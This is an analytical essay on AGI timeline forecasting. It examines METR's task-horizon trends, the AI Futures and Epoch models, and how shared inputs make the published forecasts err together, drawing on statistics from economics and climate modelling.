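The blogger titotal criticized this part of the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), objecting, among other things, that the superexponential curve makes the date nearly independent of the horizons METR measured. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. The horizon then becomes infinite after 60 months, whatever its starting value. Reaching a horizon of 2,000 hours would take 41 months if the horizon started at one hour and 50 months if it started at one minute. With exponential growth, where every doubling takes six months, starting at one minute instead of one hour would add almost three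 years.

I find this objection persuasive as a point about how much work the data does, though it doesn't show that the curve is wrong.

The team has kept superexponential growth as its central assumption, which is hard to judge from the data. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, one kind of superexponential curve. But the team's argument that horizons must eventually become infinite concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, and a superexponential curve can look exponential for years.

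The team did concede other faults in the AI 2027 model, which did not account for software improvements getting harder to find and had a bug in how it estimated the speed-up from AI between the present and the superhuman coder. With median values, the AI Futures Model moves the superhuman coder milestone from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. New parameter estimates, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments add about a year each.

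The new model also uses METR's trend differently. It treats the horizon as a function of effective compute, then calculates how much would raise the horizon to the level needed for an automated coder. The model thus uses the trend to estimate a compute requirement, as Bio Anchors used its anchors.

Modellers must still guess how long a task horizon an automated coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The two horizons are about ten doublings apart, or 3.4 years at four months per doubling. He also reports that switching his version of the model from superexponential to exponential growth moves the forecast date for the automated coder back five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, even the exponential version gives 2030.

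Two models can share METR's data and still disagree by years. One model can also be based on another. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, later built a simpler forecasting model based on the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters, which METR lists. It predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

### Three statements of a four-month doubling time

In the spring and summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI Futures Project and Anthropic each gave a doubling time of about four months. This looks like agreement between a government body, a forecasting group and an AI developer.

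AISI's figure is a new fit to METR's data. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains in a footnote that AISI used METR's 80% horizons for leading models from OpenAI's o1-preview onward and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes the 4.2-month figure to METR rather than AISI, so a reader who saw both could count one calculation as two.

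The AI Futures figures are personal estimates informed by the same data. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowers his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowers his to 4.5. They cite METR's new version, the horizons of newer models and their further analysis of existing data points.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete" has doubled roughly every four months, but its main text doesn't describe fitting a trend to data. Its examples are Claude Opus 3 at four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 at 12 hours a year after that. The last figure matches METR's 50% horizon, which is a generous reading of "reliably". The Sonnet figure is higher than METR's January estimate of 60 minutes. Growth from an hour and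 a half to 12 hours is exactly three doublings in a year, or one every four months. Over the full two years, the examples give a doubling time of 3.2 months.

Anthropic almost certainly relied on METR for at least part of this, so the three statements rest on little more than one dataset. That dataset has also produced other estimates. METR's own fit since 2024 gives a doubling time of 2.9 months for the 50% horizon, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months.

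Part of the difference between 2.9 and 4.2 months probably comes from the different success rates used. In the 2025 paper, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same speed, and the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. For Opus 4.6 it is about ten times shorter, so the 80% horizon has recently grown more slowly. The fits also cover slightly different periods.

AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, are a better candidate for independent evidence. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to keep results comparable over time. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gives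 an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

An error in METR's task lengths wouldn't affect AISI's estimate of 4.7 months, so its closeness to METR's 4.2 months supports fast growth on software-related tasks. It is weaker support for fast growth in other work, because both suites test models from the same few developers on self-contained tasks and could miss the same weaknesses. AISI's estimate is also unstable. In November 2025 it was 8 months, and a comparison then would have shown a clear disagreement. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded both of AISI's trends.

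### How METR's revisions reach the forecasts

The trend is steeper in the January version, partly because the tasks changed. On the new suite, the estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for the later GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, although it considers the new suite better overall.

AI Futures gives the switch to this version as one reason it now predicts earlier dates. In its April update, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

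The update doesn't quantify each reason's contribution, but a plain exponential gives a rough estimate. Going from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon to three working years takes about 12 doublings, which would take 5.7 years at 5.5 months each or 4.1 years at 4 months each. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens the time by another six months. The faster doubling time therefore matters about three times as much as the lower requirement. It partly reflects new evidence about AI progress, since new models kept up the pace, and partly METR's change of tasks.

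METR made a second revision on March 3, 2026, because its fitting procedure had included a penalty that made the success curves too shallow. For strong models, which fail few of the available tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

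The correction hardly changes a forecast. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month at the 89-day rate. It would also lengthen the doubling time slightly, to perhaps 92 days. By comparison, the new task suite shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which brings a milestone 12 doublings away about eight months closer. Anthropic's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 matches the corrected value of 11 hours 59 minutes, but METR's January doubling times predate the correction. Quoting the 12-hour figure with those doubling times therefore mixes versions, though in this case it makes little difference.

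### Few tasks at the top of the scale

METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as "nearly saturated". In May METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a news report, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR estimated that the model's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval covers 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

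The human times are also weakest for the longest tasks, because METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the horizons of months or years in the forecasts are far longer than any task METR has tested.

The original suite had the same problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the time horizons of 2025's leading models. Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars.

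With so few long tasks, the result for a strong model depends on choices that would otherwise matter little. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 hours |
| Rough adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
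| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, better performance on short tasks strangely gives a lower horizon. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. The horizon drops on private tasks almost entirely because that set leaves out a handful of public machine learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

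METR finds that most reasonable alternatives to its standard method lower the 50% horizon of recent models and often raise the 80% horizon, but the results stay within its wide intervals. The lowest value in the table is only 1.2 doublings below the standard one, which is less than five months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Forecasters can tolerate an error of that size in the starting point. An error that grows from one model to the next would be more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend.

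A bigger uncertainty is how a horizon translates to ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own code to solve a few real problems in it. By that measure, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours might take a maintainer 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier ones. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

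The modellers who rely most on the trend have begun to look for alternatives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say time horizons have "huge weaknesses" for predicting an automated coder, chiefly because nobody knows what horizon is required or how superexponential the growth should be. Their August update, the latest timelines update on the AI Futures Project blog in early October, adds two other measures, the leading AI developer's revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies). They prefer coding uplift.

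In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The difference must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. This calculation needs no time horizons, but its inputs are less reliable than METR's. The estimate of current uplift draws partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

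## How shared inputs make forecasts err together

Averaging several forecasts usually works better than picking one because their errors partly cancel, but an error they all share stays in the average. In the 1980s, statisticians worked out how much shared errors limit the accuracy of expert panels, and the same algebra applies to models.

### Shared and private errors

In the simplest version, each forecast's error has two parts:

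error of forecast i = s + p_i

Here s is the shared error in years, which is the same for every forecast, and p_i is the private error from one modeller's own choices. The private errors are unrelated to one another and to s.

Subtracting one forecast from another removes the shared error s, so the spread between forecasts depends only on their private errors. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2050, and five models predict 2053, 2055, 2058, 2061 and 2063. Their average is 2058, eight years late. If AGI instead arrives in 2058, the average of the same five predictions is exactly right, so nobody could tell from the predictions alone whether their average is wrong.

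Economists face the same problem when they use disagreement between forecasters to measure uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, show that the uncertainty of a combined forecast equals the disagreement plus the expected variability of future shocks that affect everyone. How well disagreement measures uncertainty therefore depends on how far ahead the forecasters look and how stable conditions are. AGI forecasters often look decades ahead in a field that changes quickly, so their disagreement is probably a poor measure of uncertainty.

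Forecasts that share no inputs can also err together, because one future shock can affect them all. If a war cut off the supply of chips, most AI forecasts would turn out to be too early, however carefully each modeller had estimated the inputs.

### The effective number of forecasts

Let σ_s be the standard deviation, or typical size, of the shared error, and σ_p that of the private errors. Averaging n forecasts divides the private variance by n but leaves the shared variance unchanged:

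variance of the average = σ_s² + σ_p² / n

The correlation between the errors of any two forecasts is the shared fraction of the total variance:

ρ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_p²)

If σ² is the total variance of one forecast, then σ_s² is ρσ² and σ_p² is (1 − ρ)σ². Substituting these into the first equation gives:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent forecasts, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The average of n correlated forecasts is therefore only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

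effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ.

Suppose five forecasts have a shared error of 8 years and private errors of 4 years. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured either one for AI forecasts. The correlation between the forecasts is 64/80, or 0.8. Someone who sees only the spread of about 4 years and assumes the forecasts are independent will divide by the square root of 5 and conclude that the average is accurate to within about 1.8 years. Its true standard error is the square root of 64 + 16/5, or 8.2 years. A single forecast has a standard error of 8.9 years, so averaging all five improves accuracy only slightly, and the effective number of independent forecasts is 1.2.

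For the five dates above, two naive standard errors on either side of the average give a range of 2054 to 2062, which excludes the true date of 2050. The correct range is 2042 to 2074.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 5 forecasts | Effective number, 10 forecasts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Even a modest correlation between experts greatly reduces the information they provide together. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, ten similar experts may provide the same information as two or three independent sources. By this formula, that happens at a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call the formula's result surprising, because an additional correlated expert usually contributes very little.

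A higher effective number doesn't always mean a more accurate average. If the private errors in the example grew from 4 years to 8, the correlation would fall to 0.5 and the effective number would rise to 1.7, but the average would be less accurate, with a standard error of 8.8 years. The effective number compares the average with a single forecast of the same quality, so careless modelling can raise it by adding private error to each forecast.

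### Correlations among economists and other experts

Researchers can directly measure the correlation between economists' forecast errors. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used a quarterly survey of US professional forecasters that goes back to 1968. They repeatedly drew random groups of forecasters, averaged each group's errors and compared that average with the error of a typical individual.

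The estimated correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth, depending on how far ahead they were forecasting, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts for the next quarter reduced the mean squared error by 16%, and averaging fifteen reduced it by only 18.5%. At the next-quarter correlations, the survey's current panel of about 40 participants is equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters of growth and 1.7 of inflation.

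A correlation of 0.8 is therefore realistic for professionals in at least one field, but AI forecasts may not have the same correlation. Economists' errors also come partly from surprises that affect all their forecasts at once, and researchers can estimate the correlation from more than fifty years of results. AGI will arrive once at most, so its forecasters have to infer the correlation from their models' inputs.

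The formula works even when some pairs of forecasts are more correlated than others. Diebold and colleagues prove that it gives the average result for groups of any size if ρ is the average covariance divided by the average variance. The same calculation can therefore include two AI models that share most of their inputs and a third that shares few. But a simple average may no longer be the best way to combine their forecasts, because the third model adds more new information.

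In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu treat an expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of information, plus some noise. Opinions become more correlated when experts weight the information similarly and less correlated when the experts are unreliable, but the most important factor is how strongly the pieces of information are correlated with each other. Two AI modellers who cite different publications can therefore make nearly the same error if both publications used the same database of training runs.

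Experts with identical information don't always agree. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine each received the same five facts and forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60.

Agreement can also be a poor sign of accuracy. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed expert panels whose forecasts could later be compared with outcomes, and found that agreement within a panel didn't predict how well it performed.

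### Which inputs are most dangerous to share

The size of a shared error in AI forecasts depends on how wrong the input is and how strongly that input affects the forecast date. The simple date formula is used here to calculate the second factor for the earlier example, which has a gap of 12.5 orders of magnitude.

| Error that all the forecasts share | Delay if compute really grows 3.6-fold a year | Delay if it really grows 10.7-fold a year |
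|---|---|---|
| Starting compute two times too low | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| Requirement ten times too high | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |
| Requirement a thousand times too high | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Growth rate g 20% too low | 5.6 years | 3.0 years |

A 20% error in g throws off the forecast slightly more than a thousandfold error in the requirement, and the error in g may have been much larger than 20%. If every forecaster assumes 3.6-fold growth and the true rate is 10.7-fold, they all predict AGI in about 22 years instead of 12. At 3.6-fold growth, the requirement would have to be almost six orders of magnitude too high to cause the same delay.

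The requirement is also far more uncertain, which narrows the difference. Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, so an error of three orders wouldn't be surprising. But she and Davidson represented that uncertainty by giving the requirement a wide distribution. Cotra used fixed rates for algorithmic progress, so much of the error from the image-classifier estimate was outside her forecast's stated uncertainty.

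Growth rates are therefore the riskiest inputs to share when forecasting an arrival date, especially the rate of algorithmic progress, because researchers disagree about it most. For takeoff speed, sharing an estimate of the return to research effort may be even riskier. If models share a slightly wrong value near 1, they could all predict an acceleration when progress would actually slow.

Other shared inputs, such as the physical limit on chip efficiency that *GATE* uses twice, are nearly harmless to an arrival date.

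### Shared inputs without agreement

Forecasts that share an input can still be far apart, partly because the same error can move them by different amounts. Suppose two models use the same growth rate, but one has a gap of 6 orders of magnitude to close and the other has 12.5. At 3.6-fold growth, they predict AGI in 11 and 22 years, almost 12 years apart. At 10.7-fold growth, they predict it in 6 and 12 years, about 6 years apart. If the faster rate is correct, their shared error in using the slower one nearly doubles their disagreement. The equation that uses the same s for every forecast is therefore an approximation, and it works best when the models have similar gaps to close.

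Models can also process the same data differently. Kokotajlo's exponential and superexponential dates for an automated coder are both based on METR's time horizons, but they are five years apart.

Errors in two inputs can also offset each other. Suppose the true gap is 12.5 orders of magnitude and the true growth rate is 3.6-fold a year, which puts AGI 22.5 years away. A modeller who overestimates the requirement a thousandfold and g by 20% will predict 23 years, which is almost right. A second modeller who borrows the first's requirement but estimates growth correctly will predict 28 years. A third who borrows the first's growth rate but has the right requirement will predict 19. The second and third forecasts are worse than the first even though each uses one more correct input, and a reader could not tell from the three dates that the models share inputs.

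Forecasts can also agree because modellers know about each other's results. Broomell and Budescu quote a 1986 description of why experts overlap, which lists "open discussion of viewpoints" along with common data and training. A modeller whose first result looks absurd to colleagues may change an uncertain input until the date seems reasonable. This would be hard to prove for any particular model, but it is a reason for caution when re-running a model with one input changed. If Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress in 2020, she might have made different choices elsewhere too.

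### How climate scientists handled the problem

Climate scientists have studied this problem in more detail than AI forecasters have. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change bases its projections on more than two dozen models from research centres around the world, and has often relied on simple averages of them. Pirtle and colleagues (2010) point out that scientists commonly treat these models as independent, and so place more confidence in a result when several models agree on it, despite many reasons to doubt that independence.

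*Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped climate models by how similar their simulated patterns of temperature or rainfall were. Models from the same institution fell close together, as did models that used versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. A 2013 follow-up, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, found that newer models matched observations better but mostly remained closely tied to their predecessors. Agreement between the two generations is therefore weak evidence that either is right, as is agreement between Bio Anchors and a forecast based on it.

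Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to measure how much climate models' errors overlap. They compared 24 models with observations from 1979 to 1999 for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind, and mapped where each model was wrong. They calculated how many distinct error patterns the 24 maps contained, on a scale from 1 if all the maps were identical to 24 if they were all uncorrelated.

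The answer was between 3 and 4. After the researchers removed the average error pattern, the part the models had most in common, it rose to between 7.5 and 9, depending on the method. Twelve models contained about 75% of the information in all 24, and the researchers estimated that a 25th would add only 1% to 1.5%.

Pennell and Reichler's numbers aren't directly comparable with Clemen and Winkler's effective number, because they describe how varied the errors are rather than how much averaging helps. When all correlations are equal, the method that gave 3 to 4 reduces to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²). Squaring ρ makes it smaller, so the result is larger than Clemen and Winkler's. A result of 3 to 4 for 24 models implies a correlation of about 0.5, for which Clemen and Winkler's formula gives an effective number of about 2.

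Pennell and Reichler also tested the most obvious explanation for the similarity, that some models came from the same centre or shared code. Removing six of these near-duplicates raised the number of distinct patterns by less than 10%, even after they had subtracted the average error. Most of the similarity must have come from something less visible, such as shared ways of simplifying the physics. This suggests a list of borrowed numbers could miss much of what AI forecasting models have in common, including the assumption that capability depends on effective compute. The climate result is limited, though, because models that make similar errors about the recent climate don't necessarily make similar errors about future warming.

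The comparison with AI forecasting is also limited because climate scientists can check their models against observations of the present climate. AI forecasters can check inputs such as spending and training compute, but they can't yet check their predicted dates for AGI.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to draw each shared input once and use it in every model. Suppose five otherwise identical models forecast how long compute will take to close the gap of 12.5 orders of magnitude, and compute is equally likely to grow 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold a year. If each model draws its own growth rate, the five usually get a mixture. Three slow draws and two fast ones give an average of 18 years, which neither growth rate would produce. Over many runs, the average has a standard deviation of 2.3 years. If all five models use the same draw, the average is always about 12 or 22 years,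 and the standard deviation is 5.2 years.

Doing this with real models would require working code for each one, inputs converted to the same units and base year, and a realistic range for each shared input. Drawing a value once doesn't help if the range excludes the true value. Forecasts based on judgment have no code to run, so the forecasters would have to say how a different input would change their forecasts.

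An easier method is to replace all the numbers from one publication at a time, rerun the models and record how far the average date moves. John Crox's re-run of the Takeoff Speeds model was a test of this kind on a single model. The replacement numbers need to come from an independent source, or they may contain the same error. Testing one source at a time can also mislead when inputs interact, as the requirement and the growth rates did in Crox's re-run. If errors in two sources offset each other, removing one source leaves the other's error with nothing to offset it, and an analyst could easily blame the wrong source.

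Both methods depend on knowing where the inputs came from. A useful record would give the original publication, its version, the unit and base year, and every adjustment since. Such a record might have revealed that *GATE* uses a requirement for 2020 algorithms in a model that starts in 2025. It would also show where inputs overlap, which a more formal calculation needs to account for. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied this problem for experts with shared information.

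In *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, Kuma and colleagues (2023) grouped climate models into families by tracing their computer code. According to the science news magazine Eos, they covered 167 models and found 12 main families. Giving each family its own weight, instead of counting every model equally, partly reconciled two generations of models that had disagreed about how sensitive the climate is to greenhouse gases. AI forecasts could be weighted by family too, but the number of relatives a model has doesn't indicate its quality, and an unusual model with no relatives could have too much influence.

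Recording, rerunning and reweighting all use existing estimates. Commissioning a separate estimate adds new evidence, and can be worthwhile even if the new estimate is less accurate. In the illustration with five forecasts, adding more of the same kind could never bring the standard error of the average below 8 years. Adding one independent forecast with a standard error of 12 years, worse than any of the original five, would reduce it to 7.1 in a simple average, or to 6.8 if the new forecast had about a third of the weight. Broomell and Budescu report that Robin Hogarth similarly concluded in 1978 that adding people who lower the average correlation in a panel of experts helps more than adding the most accurate individuals.

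An independent estimate would be hard to get because the field is small, and anyone qualified to estimate algorithmic progress has probably read Epoch AI's figures. A funder could ask a new team to write down its method and first result before comparing them with published numbers, and to collect its own data where possible. The money would be best spent on estimating growth rates, because a small error in them moves every forecast by years. Even so, no new estimate would remove the risk of a future shock that affects all the forecasts at once.

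## How much of the agreement among published forecasts is independent

Several forecasts made since 2025 put AGI, or a milestone on the way to it, around 2030 to 2034. How much they confirm one another depends on where their numbers came from. In the table below, "copied" means the modeller used an earlier figure unchanged, and "adjusted" means the modeller changed it. "Refitted" means the modeller fitted a new curve to the same data, "replaced" means the modeller switched to a different basis, and "own" means the estimate is original.

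| Forecast | Brain's computing power | Training requirement | Algorithmic progress | Compute and chip trends | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, 2020 | Adjusted from Carlsmith | Own | Adjusted from image classifiers | Own | Not used |
| Cotra's 2022 update | Copied | Adjusted | Adjusted | Adjusted | Not used |
| Takeoff Speeds model, 2023 | Adjusted from Carlsmith | Adjusted from Bio Anchors | Copied from Bio Anchors | Own | Own |
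| Direct Approach, 2023 | Not used | Replaced with a scaling law | Needs a separate forecast | Needs a separate forecast | Not used |
| Crox's re-run, 2025 | Copied | Replaced with a guess about current automation | Replaced with Epoch AI's rate | Replaced with Epoch AI's rates | Copied |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Adjusted from Carlsmith | Copied from Bio Anchors | Probably adjusted from language-model studies | Epoch AI's starting point, own growth path | Adjusted from Erdil and colleagues |
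| AI 2027 model, 2025 | Not used | Refitted from METR | Own | Own | Left out before full automation of coding |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Not used | Refitted from METR | Own | Own | Replaced with estimates of research taste |

Most of these forecasts take their training requirement from either Bio Anchors or METR's time horizons. The Direct Approach takes its requirement from neither.

Crox's re-run is less independent of the Bio Anchors family than the word "replaced" suggests. He put the AI systems of late 2024 at about 1e27 effective FLOP, guessed that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's gap to work out how much more compute full automation would take. Guessing 1% instead of 2.5% raises the requirement from 2e32 to 5e32 FLOP, which delays full automation by four or five months if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Widening the gap by three orders of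 magnitude would add almost three years, so the part of his requirement that matters most still comes from Davidson.

### What the dates refer to

| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 |
| Cotra's 2022 update | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 2040 |
| Takeoff Speeds model | AI that could automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| Crox's re-run | Full automation of the economy | 2030, the mean of three scenarios |
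| *GATE* | AGI | 2034, one run with median settings |
| AI 2027 model | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031, one run with Lifland's median settings |
| AI Futures team, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |

The Direct Approach is omitted here because it mainly supplies a requirement rather than a date. The AI Futures team reports the 2034 date as the result of running Epoch AI's model with median parameters, so the date is not the median of a distribution of dates.

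The milestones differ a good deal. An automated coder, working alone and using 5% of an AI company's compute, gets as much coding done as the company's human programmers would without AI. A superhuman coder matches a company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each. Crox's 2030 date is for automating the whole economy, including work that neither coder could necessarily do, such as running a hospital or a law firm. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected an automated coder to arrive a year before an AI that could take over all AI research. Converting every forecast to the same milestone would therefore move the METR-based dates later and remove some of the apparent agreement.

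### Why the recent dates are close together

Recent models disagree about how much compute is still missing. Crox puts the AI systems of late 2024 about 5.3 orders of magnitude short of full automation, while the default settings in Epoch AI's *GATE* leave a gap of 10.8 at the start of 2025. That difference amounts to 14 years at the growth rate in Davidson's original model, about 2.5-fold a year, but only five years at 12-fold. So forecasters who all expect fast growth will roughly agree on the date even if they agree on little else. *GATE* doesn't assume 12-fold growth, but to reach full automation in 2034 its simulated economy must close the gap at 12- to 16-fold a year, unless AI systems make up part of it by computing for longer when they run.

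The agreement among recent forecasts differs from the older agreement between Cotra and Davidson, who used the same compute requirement and the same rate of algorithmic progress. Recent forecasts use widely different requirements. They mainly share the fast growth of recent years and the assumption that capability follows from it.

The recent models also share an omission, since none of them treats training data as a separate input that could run short. Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* that this could make its dates too early, and Lifland guesses that modelling data would make his slightly later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, which covers most of the period the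 forecasts are about. If synthetic data can't fill the gap, the forecasts will probably all be too early, and averaging them won't correct the error.

The models also leave out delays in moving data between chips, an omission that affects some more than others. *GATE* cites work finding that these delays could severely limit training runs beyond 1e28 to 1e31 FLOP. With the default ceiling on software efficiency, GATE's largest run would need about 3e32 physical FLOP, 30 times the top of that range. Crox's compute requirement is low enough that the same limit would matter much less.

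Tuning probably contributes to the agreement too, and some of it is documented. Epoch AI set its gap between partial and full automation partly by noting that several forecasters expected substantial automation within a decade, which makes it less surprising that its model produced a similar date. The AI Futures team adjusts its results openly. In December Lifland moved his model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, and Kokotajlo moved his back a year. Kokotajlo's estimate from coding uplift in August 2026 gave spring 2028, almost the same as his April median of mid-2028. He chose the uncertain inputs for both calculations, although they use different data.

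Forecasters should make such adjustments when they know something the model leaves out. But the final dates then reflect what the modellers already believed, and the modellers all read each other's work.

The remaining shared input is public evidence. AI systems improved quickly between 2022 and 2026, and any sensible forecaster would have taken this into account. Forecasters who moved their dates earlier for this reason were right to do so, but they were responding to the same evidence. Some of the agreement could also be luck. Improvements to the AI Futures team's model, along with some new estimates, moved its forecast for a superhuman coder by almost five years, from January 2027 to December 2031 with median settings. That shift is larger than the whole range of the cluster, which runs from 2030 to 2034.

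### RAND's claim about independent methods

Sarma and colleagues compared surveys, prediction platforms and compute-based models, and found that all three had moved toward earlier dates. They conclude that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". They later write that compute-based forecasting has "few independent models and modelers", and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

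These statements are compatible, since a survey and a simulation are different methods no matter how few simulations exist. But the conclusion about a stronger signal holds only if their errors are independent, and using different methods doesn't guarantee that. For example, if a survey respondent and a modeller both overreact to the same product launch, their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

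The compute-based evidence also comes from fewer independent sources than it seems to. For the shift from about 2040 to about 2030, Sarma and colleagues cite Crox's re-run of Davidson's model. The other updates they cite, by Cotra and Karnofsky, both concern Bio Anchors. They also mention an "independent European policy assessment" that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but RAND published that assessment too, and Sarma and colleagues say it reviewed the same evidence.

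The review is also not an independent reading of the field in the usual sense. Language models from three companies wrote most of the text, and Sarma and colleagues directed, checked and revised the work. They watched for shared blind spots and saw no sign that the models' errors leaned in one direction. But models trained on public writing about AI forecasts are not well suited to detecting errors in that writing.

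Still, the claim is about the direction of change, which is easier to defend than any date. If survey respondents always guess ten years too early, comparing one survey with the next cancels the error. Sarma and colleagues rate the shift toward earlier dates as a highly robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. That seems right, although a shared overreaction to recent news wouldn't cancel.

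### Surveys, prediction platforms and expert panels

The best check on the models would be forecasts from well-informed people who had never read them. The candidates below fail to meet that standard in different ways.

| Source | Milestone | Median date | Dependence on the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 | Little sign of any |
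| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Little sign of any |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | General AI, by the platform's own criteria | About 2033 | Probably substantial |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | Unclear |
| Revenue extrapolation, December 2025 | AI revenue of $100 trillion a year | End of 2031 | Different data, same boom |
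| Base-rate model | Transformative AI | After 2100 | None for the date |

The surveyed researchers' forecasts probably depend least on the models. Surveys by the research group AI Impacts found a median of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, although Bio Anchors had come out in between and forecast a date almost a decade earlier. If many respondents had relied on it, the median should have moved more. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the median became 13 years earlier.

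Respondents who haven't studied forecasts may not have thought much about the question either. In the 2023 survey, the answers for full automation of labour and for machines that outperform people at every task were 69 years apart, though the two milestones sound similar. That gap is about five times as large as the 13-year shift. Sarma and colleagues also describe an old pattern in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they are asked, and the 2023 median of 24 years falls within that range.

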